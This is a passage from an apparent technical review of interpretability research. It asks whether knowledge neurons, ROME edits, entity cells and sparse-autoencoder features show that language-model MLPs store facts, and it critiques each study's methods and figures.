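The sentences contained 283 different combinations of determiner and noun. Niu and colleagues put each combination into 1,000 sentences, so that the context varied while the pair stayed fixed, and ran the search of Dai and colleagues. The table shows how often the search selected four of the neurons, as a share of the pairs with each determiner:

| BERT neuron | this | that | these | those |
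|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, neuron 1094 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 10, neuron 2096 | 88% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 11, neuron 1835 | 92% | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| Layer 11, neuron 2686 | 0% | 85% | 0% | 4% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 93% and 75% for neuron 2096. Niu and colleagues concluded that one neuron handles the plural and another the singular. They left out neuron 1835, although the search selected it more often than neuron 2096 for both singular determiners. They excluded it because it also appeared strongly for a few pairs with "these" and did not cleanly separate singular from plural when they used it. The result of one neuron per grammatical number therefore depends partly on a choice they made after the search.

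It also depends on which word is missing. When the blank is the noun, as in "Craig explored that grocery ___", the paper lists dozens of BERT neurons each for singular and plural.

Niu and colleagues then set each of the two neurons to zero and measured the effect on 24 words that can precede a noun. They divided the change in each word's probability by the smaller of its values before and after, so halving a probability counts as −100% and doubling it as +100%. Suppressing the plural neuron significantly lowered the probability of every plural word, including "two", "several" and "various", which were not used in the search. Most singular words became more likely, and words that fit both singular and plural nouns changed little. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker effect in the opposite direction, except on the adjectives "single", "unique" and "sole".

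Suppressing the plural neuron also significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", although the word is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" usually precedes a plural noun, and words such as "any", "all" and "unified" showed smaller biases of the same kind. Niu and colleagues inferred that the neuron tracks how often words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

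That inference is open to doubt. Even if the neuron encoded exactly "the next noun is plural", removing that signal would still make BERT less likely to predict "scattered", because the word is more likely before a plural noun. The neuron itself could represent grammatical number, and the frequency effect could arise from how later computation uses its output.

The broader result is sound. A procedure that picks neurons for their influence on the answer will find some whenever the answer depends on neurons, whether the answer is "Ottawa" or "those". Selection therefore can't show whether a neuron stores a fact. A network that kept both grammar and facts in its MLPs would produce the same findings.

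Niu and colleagues also suggest that the same mechanism handles grammar and facts. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested that idea across whole networks in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They studied five models on ten tasks, five grammatical and five involving skills such as reasoning and world knowledge. For each model and task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to do the task when the rest is disabled. The grammar circuits overlapped little with the circuits for other skills, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single region for grammar.

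Hanna and colleagues also ran each task through the circuits for the other tasks. Grammar circuits did better on other grammar tasks than on non-grammar tasks, and the reverse held for non-grammar circuits. This is evidence against the two kinds of task sharing a mechanism, but it concerns whole groups of tasks rather than the few neurons that the attribution method selects.

### How concentrated the neurons are

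To compare grammar with facts more systematically, Niu and colleagues measured how similar the attribution scores are across different prompts. If the same neurons matter every time, the scores form nearly the same pattern for each prompt. They scaled each of the $n$ patterns to length 1, stacked them in a matrix and computed

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the matrix's largest singular value, which measures how far the patterns point in one shared direction. The score is 1 if all the patterns are parallel and 0 if they are all at right angles. With only two prompts it equals the cosine similarity between them, ignoring its sign. Unlike a count of selected neurons, it needs no cut-off.

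Niu and colleagues report that grammar and facts fall within the same range. This is true of BERT, the model in their main text, but the appendix gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the lowest and highest scores over sets of sentences that test agreement between determiner and noun, and over 34 relations from ParaRel:

| Model | Similarity, grammar | Similarity, facts | Neurons found, grammar | Neurons found, facts |
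|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 | 1.9–9.8 | 0.2–29.0 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.1–1.3 | 1.5–42.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 | 3.4–4.9 | 0.04–18.1 |

On both measures, every factual relation in GPT-2 is more concentrated than every grammatical test. This may be because GPT-2 must predict the last word, so it could be given only the versions of the test in which the noun is the answer, and these gave less tidy results in BERT too. In BERT and LLaMA-2, the ranges for facts are so wide that almost any phenomenon would fall inside them. The figures for single relations are less reliable than the ranges. The neuron counts for BERT and GPT-2 are sorted as text (16.992 comes before 2.008) beside an alphabetical list of relations, which suggests that the labels no longer match the rows.

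The grammar neurons, like the fact neurons, were in BERT's top layers. Some earlier researchers had placed grammar in lower layers than meaning, so this is an informative finding about BERT. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of neuron share a mechanism, because the attribution method favours top layers for any answer.

### How often the answer changes

Suppressing the number neurons shifted probabilities, but BERT usually still chose the right determiner. In the sentences used to find these neurons, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%. In three variants with adjectives or irregular nouns, it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. The effect was even weaker in LLaMA-2. Niu and colleagues suggest that each neuron matters less there because the model is larger.

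For facts, they cite measurements by another team, Yao and colleagues, of how often editing knowledge neurons makes a model give the intended new answer:

| Test set | T5-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from zsRE | 22.51% | 11.34% |
| False facts from CounterFact | 47.86% | 1.66% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons concentrate information but that the rest of the model determines the final output. If so, it is misleading to say that the neurons store the fact.

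The flip rate depends heavily on how much more probable the right answer was than the wrong one before the intervention. If BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.6 and "that" a probability of 0.001, an intervention could remove most of the probability of "those" without changing the choice. A neuron can therefore contribute a lot to the right answer's probability even if suppressing it almost never changes the model's choice. The grammar and fact figures also measure different things, because suppression only removes a contribution, whereas a factual edit has to make a particular new word the most probable.

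Others have read the weak edits as a sign that facts are spread more widely than Dai and colleagues supposed. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) suggests that a fact may be spread over many neurons that each hold a little of the information, so the few neurons the method identifies have limited influence. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls the assumption that a few neurons hold each fact too rigid. On this account, the low success rates refute the claim of two to five neurons per fact but leave open whether MLPs store facts. ROME's success supports this reading, because ROME changes a whole MLP matrix and makes the new answer win almost every time.

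### The symmetry and synonymy tests

Niu and colleagues therefore needed a different objection to ROME. They proposed two tests that were harder than earlier evaluations, which had mostly checked whether an edit survives a simple rewording.

The symmetry test uses relations in which each subject has exactly one answer and each answer belongs to exactly one subject. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". Only two of ParaRel's 38 relations qualify, "capital" and "capital of", which gave 703 and 234 test cases. An edit passed if the model ranked the new reverse answer, "Canada", above the original one, "Italy".

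The synonymy test changes the wording of the answer. Niu and colleagues edited a person's field of work, for example moving the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics. They then prompted the model with "Anaxagoras is a" and checked whether it ranked "linguist" above "philosopher". There were 568 such cases. The table shows how often ROME's edits succeeded on the original prompt and how often they passed the new test:

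| Model | Edited relation | Original prompt | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | Synonymy: 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.37% | Symmetry: 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.79% | Symmetry: 25.17% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonymy: 58.36% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital of | 100% | Symmetry: 33.40% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital | 100% | Symmetry: 33.64% |

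Individual examples show the same brittleness. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia", the medical term. Niu and colleagues apply an old standard from philosophy, that replacing a term with another for the same thing should not make a true statement false. In their view, whatever ROME changes does not meet this standard.

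A model can absorb an edit and still fail the symmetry test. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada does not imply that Rome has stopped being the capital of Italy, so the model has reason to complete "Rome is the capital of" with either country and may not rank Canada above Italy. A person who came to believe the false statement about Canada, and forgot nothing, would face the same conflict. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the related point that a reversed question tests a fact only when the fact supports the inverse, and that swapping the two names may instead test whether a model reverses things it should not.

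The philosophical standard is also demanding, and people don't always meet it. Someone who has never come across the word "odontalgia" may know that dentists treat toothache but not know who treats odontalgia. People's beliefs depend on the words in which they hold them, and philosophers have long treated belief as an exception to the rule that terms for the same thing can replace each other.

### The reversal curse

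A deeper problem with the symmetry test is that models often fail it after ordinary training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each stated in only one order. After training on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest version gave the right name from a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, the model never produced the name from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

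Berglund and colleagues tried to help the models generalise by adding many paraphrases and by including other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that statements of this kind reverse. Neither change helped. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-7B gave the same result, so the failure doesn't come from restricting changes to one MLP.

They also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because the training data is unknown and the 33% covers only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent.

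These results weaken the inference from asymmetry to the claim that the MLPs don't store knowledge. If a model can learn a fact from 30 paraphrases and still lack its reverse, then one-way behaviour is a property of what the whole model has learned. A researcher who thinks knowledge must be symmetric would have to say that GPT-3 did not know who composed "Abyssal Melodies", although it answered that question almost perfectly.

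Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested reversal in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* with nine editing methods. They kept only cases in which the unedited model gave the original reverse answer, and they required the new answer to come out on top, which is harder than outranking one rival. The table gives four of the methods on LLaMA-3 8B:

| Method | What it changes | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
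|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One MLP's weights | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, by gradient descent | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
| GRACE | Hidden states, through an added table | 98.18% | 3.89% | 40.34% |
| IKE | Only the prompt, which states the new fact | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

GRACE doesn't change the original weights, but it still fails. Only IKE, which puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt, often succeeds. With IKE, the models that Xu and colleagues describe in most detail answered 38% to 54% of reverse questions correctly. Berglund and colleagues also found that models can reverse a fact they have just read. A language model can therefore reason from "A is B" to "B is A" but doesn't apply that reasoning to what training puts in its weights.

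This last finding partly supports Niu and colleagues, because the network as a whole can handle a fact the way they expect knowledge to be handled, while an entry in its weights can't. But the finding applies to weights in general and gives no reason to single out the MLPs.

BERT, where Dai and colleagues looked for neurons, is different because it is trained to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, so it can learn to predict either name in a fact from the other. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned a large version of BERT on facts about fictional celebrities. It correctly answered 86.4% of reverse questions about facts whose reverse it had never seen as a sentence. When they never masked the name that the reverse question asks for during training, accuracy fell to zero.

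Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP activations at the blank for each fact and its reverse, and found them about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the change in activations from a fact to its reverse, but it couldn't reliably distinguish this from the change between two facts about the same subject. They concluded that BERT stores the two directions as separate entries. Some distance was inevitable, because the two blanks call for different words and a late MLP's activations partly reflect the word the model is about to predict. Still, the result suggests that a model could pass the symmetry test without storing the two directions as one fact, which makes the test a poor measure of knowledge in both directions.

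### What an edit at the subject can change

ROME's failure on symmetry also follows almost directly from its arithmetic. Using the notation of the previous section, ROME adds a correction to the MLP's output matrix $W$. When a new activation pattern $k$ arrives, the edited matrix gives

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Here $k_*$ is the pattern for the edited subject, $v_*$ is the new output and $C$ records how activations vary together in ordinary text. $s(k)$ measures how closely the incoming pattern matches the edited subject's. When the subject is Canada, $s(k)$ is 1 and the MLP outputs the new vector, which leads to "Rome". The word "Canada" never appears in "Rome is the capital of", so the edit would not have much effect there unless the pattern at "Rome" resembled the pattern for Canada.

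The low symmetry scores confirm a limitation that Meng and colleagues reported in their original paper. They describe ROME's associations as directional and note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need two separate edits. Most of this limitation would exist whatever the MLP had stored before the edit.

"Tooth pain" fails for the same reason, since it ends in a different word from "toothache" and produces a different pattern. A grammatical example from Niu and colleagues also fails for this reason. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The edit also affected other sentences about the authors but left "The pilots near the taxi drivers" unchanged. They present this as evidence that ROME alters only associations between particular tokens. But ROME is meant to change one subject and leave the others alone,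 and a user who edited Canada's capital would not want France's to change.

The synonymy test on fields of work is more informative, because the subject stays the same and the edit is fully active. The new vector raised "linguist" above "philosopher" in just over half of the cases, so it seems to carry part of the meaning of "linguistics" along with the word. But because ROME optimises the vector to produce "linguistics", the test provides little evidence of what the layer contained about Anaxagoras before the edit. Hase and Bansal found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that edits also work at layers where tracing does not place the fact, so successful and failed edits are equally weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

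All of these edits act at the subject. Dai and colleagues instead looked for neurons at the masked token, where the state may already combine the subject and the relation. The symmetry and synonymy scores are for ROME alone, so they are relevant to the claim that middle layers store facts at the subject's name, but hardly to the claim that late neurons store them at the final position.

Niu and colleagues' causal tracing of grammar bears more directly on the final position. For facts, Meng and colleagues had found MLPs important early, at the subject, and attention important late. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 XL, Niu and colleagues found that MLPs mattered most in layers 30 to 35 of 48, above the layers where attention mattered most. They also found an MLP effect at the late site for facts, though a weaker one. The split between early MLPs and late attention is thus less regular than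 Meng and colleagues proposed, and late MLPs contribute to some predictions. Tracing can't show whether these MLPs retrieve a stored item or generally favour a kind of word, such as plural verbs.

### What would count as knowledge

Whether MLPs store knowledge or only patterns depends on how "knowledge" is defined. *Memory³* (2024) uses a broad definition, in which part of a model counts as specific knowledge if its output is fixed and the inputs that trigger it share a clear pattern. The paper's example is a neuron that responds to "China" and "capital" and promotes "Beijing". A rule that one particular word follows two others also meets this definition. Token expression patterns are then a kind of knowledge, and Niu and colleagues' conclusion does not follow.

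A stronger definition requires an edited model to give the new answer under varied wordings and to leave other facts unchanged. ROME's edits mostly meet this requirement, since they hold under paraphrase far more often than they fail. Editing the neurons that Dai and colleagues identified works much less well, and often doesn't produce the new answer even on the original prompt.

Niu and colleagues need an even stronger definition, under which knowing a fact includes knowing its reverse and its restatement in other terms. Their conclusion then follows for MLP edits, but also for fine-tuned models and for many of the facts GPT-4 had learned about celebrities' parents, so it doesn't distinguish MLPs from the rest of the network. To show that it is specific to MLPs, they would need cases where the model knew a fact in both directions, with other components like attention holding it in a form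 that works both ways.

The model could also store each direction of a fact separately, with one entry leading from Canada to Ottawa and another from Ottawa to Canada. Training text contains both orders for well-known facts, so a model could answer both questions from separate entries and appear to have a single belief. Editing one entry would then leave the other intact, as in the symmetry test. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that fill in masked words in any order. In such a model, the reverse of an edited fact can be available even when an edit fitted to one direction doesn't reach it, so the paper's method edits the fact in both directions.

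A more direct test would involve no editing. A researcher could take facts that BERT answers in both directions, silence the neurons that the attribution method finds for "The capital of Canada is", and measure how well the model still completes "Ottawa is the capital of". If performance dropped equally in both directions, but not on unrelated questions about capitals and Canadian cities, the neurons would represent something closer to the fact itself than to one way of expressing it.

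## Does changing a neuron's output show that it stores a fact?

Dai and colleagues silenced a few neurons, saw the right answer become less probable, and took this as support for their proposal that the neurons store the fact. Their inference involves three claims about a neuron: that it influences the answer, is specific to the fact, and stores the fact. An experiment can support one of these claims without settling the others.

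A neuron influences the answer if changing its activation changes the probability of "Ottawa". One intervention with a sensible control is enough to show this.

A neuron is specific to the fact about Canada's capital if changing its output affects the model's answer about that capital but not its other answers. Close comparisons are the most informative, such as the capital of France, which has the same relation, and the currency of Canada, which has the same subject. The change should also have its effect on a reworded prompt such as "Canada's capital is", which expresses the same fact.

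A neuron stores the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital if its own weights supply the link from Canada to Ottawa. Its input vector has to respond to Canada and capital together, and its output vector has to raise "Ottawa" above other capitals. The hidden state that reaches it must not already favour Ottawa, or the neuron is only amplifying an answer that another component produced. One test is to decode the neuron's contribution by itself, and another is to copy its activation into a prompt about France and see whether the model answers "Ottawa".

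A neuron could also store a fact without showing any influence, if another neuron holds a copy and makes up for the silenced one.

### Silencing the neurons in GPT-2 small

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, described the last MLP of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons, as a switching system. Seven neurons fire on most tokens, and another, number 2123, fires mainly when those seven don't. In a follow-up, *Darkness Visible*, Balogh assigned roles to 27 neurons in this layer, including five that push the prediction towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and". He then asked which neurons Dai and colleagues' attribution method would select there.

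He scored the layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to his group of 27, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If the neurons stored particular facts, different ones should have ranked highest for a prompt about Paris and a prompt about the chemical symbol for gold.

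Balogh notes that the comparison with a random choice favors his argument, since neurons with strong effects on the output will score highly on any measure of influence. The recurrence of the same neurons is better evidence. It also differs sharply from the result in BERT, where facts with different relations rarely shared neurons. Part of this difference may arise because Balogh took a fixed number of neurons from one layer instead of applying a cut-off relative to the highest score. A test on paraphrases would probably not have removed the recurring neurons, since a neuron that scores highly on nearly every prompt should score highly on paraphrases too.

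Silencing the 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, barely changed for two, and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh concludes that the neurons route information rather than store facts, and compares them to highway signs, which affect where cars go without containing the destinations.

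The rise is puzzling, because a neuron's attribution score equals how much the answer's probability falls when that neuron alone is set to zero. But Balogh silenced 20 neurons together.

A small example shows how the two results can both be true. Suppose the only candidates are "Paris", "the" and "a", and each has a score of 0 before two neurons act. Neuron A lowers the score of "the" by 3 and raises that of "a" by 4. Neuron B raises the score of "the" by 4 and lowers that of "a" by 3.

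| Active neurons | Score of "Paris" | Score of "the" | Score of "a" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 15.5% |
| Only B | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1.8% |
| Only A | 0 | −3 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |

Silencing either neuron lets the other push one rival far ahead, so each has an attribution score of about +0.14. Silencing both more than doubles the probability of "Paris". The attribution method would select both neurons, although neither contains anything about Paris.

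This may be what happens in GPT-2 small, where several of the recurring neurons promote common words. A less interesting explanation is that some of the 20 neurons lower the answer's probability, so silencing them should raise it. Dai and colleagues would not have called these neurons knowledge neurons, because their cut-off keeps only neurons with high positive scores. Balogh's 20 would include them if he ranked neurons by the size of their scores regardless of sign, but he does not specify whether he did. Silencing the 20 neurons one at a time would show which explanation is right.

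The neurons clearly influence the answer either way, but the experiment undermines the inference from a high score that they jointly support the fact.

The same layer helps the model predict ordinary text. Silencing the 20 exception-handling neurons among those Balogh named raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2.1%, and he found in the earlier paper that removing the whole MLP raised it by 16.9%. His explanation is that the layer helps in the common case, where the next word is often a function word, but makes rarer factual completions somewhat worse.

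All of this comes from one layer of a 124-million-parameter model, and the silencing test used 20 prompts. The switching pattern did not appear in layer 11 of GPT-2 medium or large, but this is a weak test because layer 11 is the last layer of the small model and only a middle layer of the larger ones. Balogh predicts that the pattern will appear in their final layers. He also suggests that a narrow MLP may have to switch sharply while wider ones may not. He leaves open whether the original findings in BERT, which processes text in both directions, reflect storage.

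### Neurons for a fact or for a question

In GPT-2 small, the selected neurons were too general to belong to one fact. Chen and colleagues found that many of the neurons in three models were instead specific to one wording of a fact.

They used the ParaRel templates and three versions of the attribution method, including that of Dai and colleagues. For each fact, they found the neurons for every paraphrase separately and computed a consistency score:

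$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one paraphrase}}{\text{number of neurons found for any paraphrase}}$$

They set a threshold and called facts below it inconsistent. The table uses a fixed threshold, and all rows except the second use the method of Dai and colleagues:

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent facts | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| Inconsistent by all three methods | 42% | 55% | 77% |
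| Average score of consistent facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average score of inconsistent facts | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The percentages depend on the threshold. One chosen to separate the two groups as cleanly as possible gives 59%, 79% and 77% in the first row. The average scores are more informative. Even among the facts classed as consistent, about four in five neurons appeared for only one paraphrase.

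A tiny change in a prompt's wording can affect which neurons are identified. For the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus and the position of mayor, prompts using "has the position of" and "holds the position of" gave different neurons. The same change made little difference for Suleiman I and the position of Shah.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. With a relative cut-off, a neuron near the boundary can be selected for one paraphrase but not the next, even though its score barely changes. Chen and colleagues counted neurons that appeared in any two sets to reduce this effect. The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three build on integrated gradients and may share its weaknesses.

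The result also changes how to interpret the original filter. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that recurred across paraphrases, which discarded the neurons that Chen and colleagues count as evidence of inconsistency. A strict filter would leave almost no neurons for an inconsistent fact, but Dai and colleagues adjusted the filter for each relation to reach a target number of neurons, which would hide the inconsistency.

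To check that the inconsistency matters in practice, Chen and colleagues erased facts by setting the neurons' output weights to zero. They erased either the neurons for a single prompt or the neurons for all the paraphrases together. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better except in the last column:

| Model | Neurons erased | Erased on the original prompt | Erased on paraphrases | Unrelated facts kept | Rise in perplexity |
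|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | One prompt's | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 6% |
| GPT-2 | All paraphrases' | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 202% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | One prompt's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | All paraphrases' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons for one prompt left the model able to answer nearly all the paraphrases. Erasing the neurons for every paraphrase stopped it from answering more of them but badly damaged the model. But for consistent facts in LLaMA-3, erasing one prompt's neurons worked about as well on paraphrases (0.30) as on the original prompt (0.28).

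The contrast between consistent and inconsistent facts follows partly from the definition of consistent facts as those whose paraphrases share neurons. The results for the larger sets are also hard to interpret without a comparison that erases the same number of random neurons, because a model whose perplexity has doubled or tripled will fail many questions regardless of what the erased neurons did. The clearest finding is the low score on paraphrases after a small edit, which shows that a neuron can influence one expression of a fact and hardly affect another.

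Chen and colleagues propose that a set of neurons belongs to a particular query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects the set when the model processes the query. They call this query localization. To test the role of attention, they found positions that received unusually high attention and lowered or raised the attention scores there. Lowering the scores reduced the activations of the query's own neurons and the probability of the answer, while the activations of random neurons and of the neurons for other paraphrases changed little.

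This shows that the neurons depend on attention, as any neuron at the final position must if it responds to the subject. It doesn't show whether attention delivers the subject's identity or the answer, because lowering attention would reduce the neurons' activations in either case. Chen and colleagues also found that raising attention had less effect than lowering it, and inferred that attention selects facts and doesn't store them. But the benefit of extra attention could be limited in the same way if attention were carrying a stored answer.

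Their own editing method complicates the proposal. It scores each neuron by its average attribution across paraphrases, minus a penalty for variation. Erasing the neurons it selected for inconsistent facts in LLaMA-3 scored 0.30 on paraphrases, compared with 0.04 for neurons selected from a single prompt, and raised perplexity by only 9%. Even facts classed as inconsistent therefore have some neurons that matter across wordings. The 0.30 score is low, but it suggests that these neurons are tied partly to the fact and partly to the phrasing.

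Wording also changes the results of causal tracing, which works on layers instead of neurons. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring such methods, reports that the trace for the Eiffel Tower and Paris pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the sentence. For the Space Needle and Seattle, two phrasings gave layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, but they make it less likely that the problem is specific to gradients.

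### Neurons for a person or place

The best recent evidence for single neurons comes from early in the computation. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama, whatever the question. They call these neurons entity cells, after the idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother.

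They chose 200 popular people, places and works, and wrote prompts that varied the attribute, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name and standardised the activations against 399 generic prompts. Each neuron then received a stability score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

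Neurons that activate strongly and steadily score high, and the top-scoring neuron became the candidate cell for that entity. The selection does not use the answer, so a later effect on answers does not simply follow from the selection rule, as it does with the attribution score.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by factors down to −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. They scaled the result so that 1 is normal recall and 0 is roughly the model's recall for an unknown name. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced recall about Obama to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required a large loss of recall for the entity without general damage to the model.

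This is much better evidence of specificity than Dai and colleagues had for their neurons, because the comparison is with another entity of the same type. But the intervention is harsher than silencing the neuron. At a factor of −3, the neuron writes its usual vector reversed and three times as strong. Recall may fail because this disrupts later layers, even if the model could recall the fact without the neuron.

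The second experiment tested whether a cell is enough to bring facts back. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the state at X to an average over many entities, and then switched on one entity's cell. They used 109 questions for which the model had a correct answer among its five most likely next tokens when it saw the real name. The right cell restored a correct answer to the top five in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for either the average state alone or a different entity's cell. Switching on one neuron worked almost as well as switching on several.

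Two design choices may inflate the 63.3% figure. For each entity, Yona and colleagues tried activation strengths up to 200 and kept the best one. They also checked only the first token of the answer. Neither choice is likely to account for the gap between 1.8% and 63.3%, though.

Misspellings of Obama's name mostly led to the same neuron, as did "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons track who or what the text is about rather than a particular string of letters. But some of the neurons they list may respond more to a word than to an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the activation at the last token.

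The effects were much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of those, cells that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, so ordinary further training largely preserves these cells. Qwen3-8B also had candidate cells in early layers, but their effects were weaker. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as reproducible but dependent on the model.

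Entity cells are specific to a subject rather than to a fact. Switching on the Obama cell helps the model answer questions about his spouse and other questions about him. Its output vector could in principle contain several of his attributes, but Yona and colleagues interpret it as an access point that identifies the subject for later components, which then supply the facts. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that models need little processing of the subject beyond the first few layers. The cells support the view that the subject's position matters early, but they provide little evidence about the neurons that Dai and colleagues found at the masked token.

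### Features instead of neurons

This lack of specificity may come from treating individual neurons as the unit of storage. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activation across many neurons. Gemma-2 2B, for example, has about 230,000 MLP neurons, far fewer than the number of facts in its training text. If a model stores facts this way, a single neuron would contribute to many unrelated facts.

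Sparse autoencoders try to recover the patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, drawn from a much larger set. *The Knowledge Microscope* compared such features with neurons on ParaRel facts in two Gemma-2 models. Removing the most active features or the selected neurons lowered the answer's probability by these relative amounts:

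| What the researchers removed | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% |
| Features of the MLP's activations | 73% | 78% |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 42% | 55% |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% |

The residual stream features have the largest effect, but they are the least informative about MLPs, because the residual stream contains everything that attention and earlier layers have written. Removing one of its features could remove an answer that attention had just written there. It is fairer to compare neurons with features of the MLP's activations, since both describe the same numbers. The features still have a clear advantage in that comparison.

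MLP features were also easier to interpret than neurons. A language model predicted when each feature or neuron would activate, and its predictions correlated with the real activations at about 0.6 for features and 0.13 to 0.18 for neurons.

The study then tested whether the units respond only to the right facts. It chose five relations and varied the share of prompts about them from 0% to 100%, keeping the total at 2,591 facts. The activations of the associated features rose steadily with the share. The neurons' activations changed little, and were well above zero even when no prompt was about the chosen relations. This is good evidence that features separate groups of facts better than neurons do. But the groups were relations, so a feature that responds to any question about official languages would pass the test as easily as one that links a particular country to its language.

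A practical test dealt more directly with individual facts. The researchers trained the models on 1,500 invented private details, such as a person's social security number, each phrased six ways, and then tried to erase them by changing MLP weights. Edits guided by features worked on other phrasings about 70% of the time and preserved about 70% of unrelated answers. Edits guided by neurons worked on other phrasings about 25% of the time and preserved about 20% of unrelated answers.

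This also matters for the query localization results. If the model spreads a fact over a pattern of neurons, a method that picks the strongest few may pick different ones for each phrasing even though the pattern is stable. Failing to find stable neurons would then be evidence against storage in single neurons, but not against storage in the MLP's weights. The comparison can't settle this alone, because a feature is a description the autoencoder learned, and the researchers had to map it back onto the model's weights to make an edit.

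### Looking for the fact in the neurons' output

The claim that neurons store facts is the hardest of the three to test, and *Darkness Visible* is one of the few studies to test it directly. Balogh collected 160 factual prompts in 15 categories and added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons outside his named group, starting with the strongest. At each step, he checked where the right answer ranked in the vocabulary.

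The answer reached the top ten for 18 of the 160 prompts, or 11%, and its median rank was about 1,900. Most of these 18 prompts were phrases with few possible endings, such as the speed of light in kilometres per "second". None of the 15 capital cities reached the top ten, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd in the prompt about France. Balogh infers that the layer amplifies or suppresses what attention has already put in the residual stream.

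The capitals are poor evidence for this, because GPT-2 small's normal output ranked "Paris" only fifth and "Moscow" seventh. Dai and colleagues would not have counted these as known facts, and nobody can locate a fact in a model that lacks it. The blue whale is a better example because the model ranked "whale" first, yet the neurons' combined contribution ranked it 26,557th.

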